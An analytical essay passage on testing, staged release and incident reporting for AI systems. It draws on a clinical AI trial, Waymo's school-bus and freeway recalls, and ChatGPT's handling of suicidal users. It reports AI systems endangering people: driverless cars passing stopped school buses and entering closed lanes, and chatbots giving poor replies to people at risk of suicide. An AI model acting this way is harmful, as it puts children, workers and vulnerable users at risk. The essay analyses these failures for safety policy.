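Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjusted estimate favours the tool while the raw rates don't, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit but don't demonstrate one.

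Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The lack of an effect on patients despite these improvements suggests that the earlier fall in errors was a weak guide to how patients fared. But many patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does, and the trial gave clinicians none of the extra encouragement to use the tool that Penda had provided in the earlier study. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had fully followed the advice in only 195 cases.

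Individual successes are still easy to find. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer says she would have sent home a child with a heart defect if AI Consult had not been checking her work. A randomised trial is needed to tell whether such cases outnumber those in which the tool misleads somebody.

The safety board reviewed the trial after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending it. At the rates found in the full trial, those patients would have had about 21 treatment failures and three or four hospitalisations or deaths, so the review could have detected only a large danger. The researchers set no formal rule for stopping early because of a benefit. By the end, 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths had occurred, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but warn that the trial could not detect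 rare, severe harms. They cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Narrow release and California's permits

A narrow release is the first stage that measures how a system performs without a person checking each decision. Limiting the number of cars or users limits the total harm but doesn't make any single trip or conversation safer. Passengers and users bear the risk, along with third parties who didn't choose it.

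This stage doesn't reveal hazards outside the operating domain. A car that stops when it can't interpret its surroundings may cause little trouble on a street with a 25-mile-an-hour limit but a serious crash on a freeway, so a good record in the city is weak evidence that the service would be safe on faster roads. Each extension exposes people to new risks and may need its own period of supervision.

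California requires driverless car companies to pass through stages of this kind. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for a permit to operate commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather if public safety requires it.

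The test miles also have to represent the conditions in which the vehicles will operate. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reports that a late 2025 draft of the rules for heavy vehicles required the driverless test miles to cover the whole intended operating domain, with at least 100,000 of them in California.

Fifty thousand miles of driving is enough to detect only a very dangerous system. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about a third of a crash over 50,000 miles. A car three times as dangerous would average one injury crash over that distance and would have a 37 per cent chance of having none. The zero-death test requires 275 million miles, more than 5,000 times as far. California's mileage requirement ensures that a company has some experience on the road, but most of the evidence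 that the car is safe has to come from the safety case.

### The FDA and chatbots for mental health

An operating domain is harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a car. A car can check its position on a map and stop when heavy rain begins, but a chatbot cleared for adults with mild depression has to work out whether a user is an adult and whether they have become suicidal since yesterday. Koko's classifier missed over a third of the posts that human readers judged to be crises. Therabot directs anyone who mentions suicide to a hotline, but that protects only people who mention it.

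In the United States, a chatbot intended to treat a psychiatric condition can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by then, but none for a mental health condition, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The law firm Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) confirmed in December that the agency had yet to approve any generative AI tool for mental health. At the meeting, the FDA did not set out a sequence of stages for such tools, and its background paper for the advisers carries a notice that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

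The meeting's scope was also narrow. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the products under discussion as those intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said the committee would not focus on generative AI tools available to the general public. The discussion of how to test products before release centred on those sold as therapy, although a suicidal person may write the same message to a general chatbot.

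## Learning from incidents after release

No regulator required ChatGPT to go through stages like these before suicidal people began writing to it. Even when a company does go through them, its system will fail in new ways once it is widely used. The company then has to notice each failure, correct it and check that the correction worked, while the system continues to affect people. Waymo and OpenAI have both been doing this since 2025, with mixed results.

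### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm (a folding sign on its side), because children may be about to cross the road. Between May and 11 November 2025, Waymo's driverless cars drove past stopped school buses six times in Atlanta, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). None of the cars hit anyone.

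The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after a local television station broadcast video of one case. The car had driven around the bus, close to where children were getting off, and then past the stop arm on the bus's left side. NHTSA (2025) noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened before.

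Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company corrected the software in every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

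In a letter on 5 November, Waymo assured Austin's school district that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that it knew of 19 violations since the school year began, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of these five, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (Austin ISD, 2025). The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district employee told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

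Some of the five cars may not have had the correction, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. That delay can't explain the next violation, on 1 December. The following day Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. The recall took no cars off the road, because Waymo had already updated all 3,067 of them. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect.

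The fault described in the recall report accounts for only some of the cases. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, but the two districts had recorded 26 violations by early December. The Atlanta cases also began three months before the August release.

In early December the Austin district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The company said the session was to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. On 19 December,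 an adult and a child crossed in front of a Waymo car that slowed down but did not stop, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026). Children were visible in seven of the 22 cases the bus cameras had recorded by then.

The violation on 12 January also involved a human mistake. According to a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. A car should stop and ask for help when it can't interpret a situation, but this safeguard depends on the remote worker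 answering correctly.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. At the rate of 1.5 violations a week that Austin reported in 2025, ten weeks of school would have produced about 15 violations. The lack of citations is therefore good evidence that some later change succeeded, if the cameras and the police were working as before.

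### Why the first fixes were not enough

In January, Waymo said that it had seen "material improvement" since the November update. The district's count is too small to show whether this was true. Because of holidays, the eight weeks after the district's letter included only about five weeks of school. At the old rate, Waymo's cars would have committed seven or eight violations in those weeks, and the district recorded five. Even if the rate had not changed, a count of five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Waymo may have had better evidence from its own records of how its cars behaved around buses, but it has not published the rate of violations.

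The session in the car park was far too short to check a correction. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 500. If the two cars had each met a bus once a minute for four hours, they would have had 480 encounters between them and a 38 per cent chance of making no mistake. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 500 takes about 1,500 encounters without a mistake.

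The data were probably also of the wrong kind. Seven real buses can provide many examples of flashing lights and stop arms, but in the fault Waymo described, the car had already stopped for the bus and then misjudged whether it was in the way. That judgement depends on what everyone nearby is doing. On 12 January, several drivers passed the bus while the Waymo car waited. That situation is hard to reproduce in a car park unless somebody already suspects that it matters.

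Travis Pickford, an assistant chief in the district's police department, told FOX 7 that about 98 per cent of drivers cited in the first semester were not cited again. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is unfair to the company in one way, because a fleet meets far more school buses than a single driver does. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses. But Pickford is right that repetition matters. A ticketed driver can decide to stop next time, while Waymo had to find and correct a fault in software that all its cars shared.

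### Freeway construction zones

Waymo had already passed through California's permit stages when it began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, noted that crashes are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, 2025, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). So the company already knew about the kind of hazard that later caused problems.

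On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that a passenger in a car that drove through a construction zone that month said it had sped up despite the signs and police lights, and that he had expected to die.

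Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall in June. It intended the new software to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down if it might be inside one. It also let remote workers help more once a car had entered a zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and in September Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin.

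On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling their operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

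Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other cities too, but continued testing with trained staff at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It pointed out that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. On 19 November it filed two more recalls (The Straits Times, 2026, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something then temporarily obstructed the officer.

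Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". They make up a tiny share of its trips, but the mistakes came in groups. Cars that run the same software are likely to fail in the same place on the same day, as seven did on 18 May. Shared software also means that a good correction can reach the whole fleet within two weeks.

In both recall reports, a sensible goal overrode a more important one. One car put not blocking a school bus ahead of staying behind it, and another put avoiding some other hazard ahead of keeping out of a closed lane. Engineers can improve the recognition of cones or stop arms by collecting more pictures of them, but to find a conflict between goals, they need scenes in which both goals apply. A simulator could generate many such scenes without putting a child or a construction worker at risk, so it's hard to argue that only real incidents could have revealed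 these faults, although they did reveal which conflicts Waymo had missed.

### ChatGPT and suicidal users

The Austin district could tell Waymo within days that a car had passed a bus, because the buses carried cameras. OpenAI usually has only the conversation itself. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026, that would be 1.35 million people a week.

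The estimate is uncertain because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's detection software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who showed no signs, these false alarms would account for about 0.1 percentage points, or two thirds of the estimate. Stricter software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people in danger. OpenAI warns that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve.

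OpenAI said that to correct ChatGPT, it defines the kinds of harm, measures them using tests and real conversations, asks outside experts to review the definitions, retrains the model, and measures again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the update it announced in October 2025, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's replies.

OpenAI reported that its new model's replies on suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards about 65 per cent less often in real use. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations on these subjects found 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77 per cent with the previous version of GPT-5 to 91 per cent with the new model. OpenAI chose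 these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9 per cent is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

These are large gains, but OpenAI measured them itself, against its own description of a good reply. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. None of the measures shows whether fewer people came to harm. A large percentage reduction can also leave many poor replies. If, for illustration, the earlier model had replied poorly to one in ten of the 1.35 million people, that would be 135,000 people a week. A 65 per cent reduction would still leave about 47,000.

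OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify when they may need support. Parents who used ChatGPT's parental controls already received such warnings about their teenage children. Both features can alert someone who may not otherwise know that the user is in danger, which better replies alone cannot do.

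Families have also sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots led relatives to suicide or supported them in it. By February 2026, a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, saying that the first filings often leave out relevant facts. A lawsuit can reveal a conversation that outsiders would otherwise never see, but it may take years, and it is meant to decide who is liable in a particular case.

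One family chose not to sue and instead gave their daughter's conversations with ChatGPT to a journalist. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Laura Reiley describes how her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Months later, a friend found the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop. She had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she had kept from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. ChatGPT had advised her to seek professional help, make a safety plan and contact a crisis line.

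Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would probably have told the people around her more, and might still be alive. Nobody can establish that from the record, but if she is right, the harm came from months of confiding in a program instead of a person, and correcting individual replies would not have prevented it. Much of the chatbot's advice would also have met the standards OpenAI later used to measure its progress.

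### The case for releasing early

The best-known argument for releasing a system before it is nearly perfect comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who published *The Enemy of Good* with RAND in 2017. They compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, releasing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The argument rests on four premises:

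1. Human drivers will go on killing many people for as long as society waits.
2. Developers can tell when their cars have become somewhat safer than the average driver.
3. The cars will keep getting safer after release, partly because of what developers learn on the road.
4. The total number of deaths is what matters.

Therefore society should allow the cars as soon as they are somewhat safer.

A simplified example shows how large the benefit could be. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and at the 2013 death rate that would kill roughly 33,000 people. Suppose driverless cars took over a fifth of that driving, where human drivers would have caused 6,600 deaths a year. If the cars began 10 per cent safer than human drivers and improved steadily to 90 per cent safer over ten years, they would be 50 per cent safer on average and save 33,000 lives in that decade. A country that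 waited ten years for the better cars would save none of those lives.

Developers can hardly tell before release that a car is slightly safer than human drivers, since by Kalra's earlier calculations with Paddock that would take billions of miles of driving. A regulator that tried to approve cars at 10 per cent safer would have to rely on simulation and other indirect evidence. It might approve cars that were 10 per cent more dangerous, which in the example would cause 660 more deaths a year until somebody noticed.

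The premise that cars keep improving has some support. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But an update can make a car worse, as the August 2025 release did around school buses. If the cars in the example stayed only 10 per cent safer throughout the decade, they would save 6,600 lives instead of 33,000. Early release would still be better than waiting, but by much less. A serious crash could also lead regulators to stop a whole programme, which would delay its later benefits.

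Counting only total deaths is the most controversial part of the argument. Suppose driverless cars reduce a city's road deaths from 100 to 60 a year but raise those among construction workers from 2 to 6. The workers didn't choose the added risk, and they may never ride in a driverless car. Defenders of early release can fairly reply that keeping human drivers also kills people who never agreed to the risk. In this example, it would mean 40 more deaths a year, mostly of people who are just as blameless.

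When journalists asked about school buses, Waymo's spokespeople repeatedly answered that its cars had twelve times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. That comparison justifies having the cars on the road, but it doesn't justify leaving a known failure in place, because it can be true while the same cars keep driving past school buses. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the Atlanta incident an "edge case", meaning an unusual situation, but even very unusual situations will recur for a fleet that drives two million miles a week.

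The usual remedy for a repeated failure is to limit where or when the system operates, which may sacrifice little of its overall benefit. Austin's demand would have sacrificed a fair amount, because it would have removed Waymo's cars for more than eight hours every school day and left passengers to travel with human drivers. Waymo could have offered a narrower limit, such as avoiding streets with bus stops during those hours. It did accept a limit of this kind in May, when it withdrew its cars from freeways but kept its service on city streets.

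The argument is much weaker for chatbots that talk to suicidal people. Kalra and Groves could start from a known death rate for human drivers. A chatbot has to be compared with what its users would otherwise have done, such as calling a friend, seeing a therapist or telling nobody. No one knows how many would have died in each case, so no one can say whether a new chatbot is 10 per cent safer or 10 per cent more dangerous.

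### How incident reporting works

Releasing a system and correcting it later is easier to defend when other developers can also learn from each incident. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation in response to a report under this order that a Waymo car had struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

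The order covers crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger a report. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in response to a media report, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Without the television video and the cameras on Austin's buses, NHTSA might have learned of the problem only after a car hit a child.

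Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 paper from Stanford University, propose a similar system for AI in general. They model it on adverse event reporting, through which drug companies, hospitals and others tell a regulator about harm that may be connected to a product. Whoever designs such a system has to settle six things:

- which events people must or may report
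- what information a report contains
- who has to report
- how soon
- who receives the information and how they use it
- what penalties or protections encourage people to comply

It is difficult to decide which events companies should have to report. If the duty is too broad or vague, they may send the regulator many poor reports, or do the minimum. Gailmard and colleagues therefore recommend starting with compulsory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of milder ones. This would keep the work manageable, but passing a stopped school bus without injuring anyone might fall into the voluntary group, and companies have little reason to volunteer evidence against themselves. A regulator could capture more of these events by also requiring reports of certain near misses that outsiders can verify, such as passing a stopped school bus when the police issued a citation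 for it.

Sharing reports matters most when incidents are rare. Suppose ten companies' cars all have the same fault, which injures somebody once every 100 million miles, and each company's cars drive 10 million miles a year. A company that learns only from its own cars will wait ten years on average for its first case, and at least ten people will be hurt before all ten companies have learned of the fault. If every company sees every report, all ten can start looking for the fault after the first injury, which will come after about one year on average.

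Companies' cars do not all have the same faults. Another developer can't install Waymo's school bus correction, because the fault arose from Waymo's own prediction software. But that developer can read the recall report and test whether its own cars drive away from a stopped school bus when they calculate that they are blocking it. The first injury, or in this case the first near miss, then gives every developer a new test, although reports alone can't show how common a failure is.

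For chatbots, even collecting reports is at an early stage. When Gailmard and colleagues wrote, Congress had not passed any bill that included such reporting for AI. The public AI Incident Database collects news stories about harm from AI, including the school bus cases, but it only covers incidents that somebody has noticed and published. A better system could accept reports from relatives and clinicians as well as companies. If a family found conversations like Rottenberg's, they could send the relevant part to a trusted body, which would remove identifying details and turn the pattern into a test for every developer.

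Such a system would still miss people whose relatives never look at their conversations, and those who died cannot consent to sharing what they wrote. A report would seldom show whether the chatbot had contributed to the death, but developers could still learn from it. If a chatbot had been a suicidal person's only confidant for months, developers could test whether their own chatbots would do the same.
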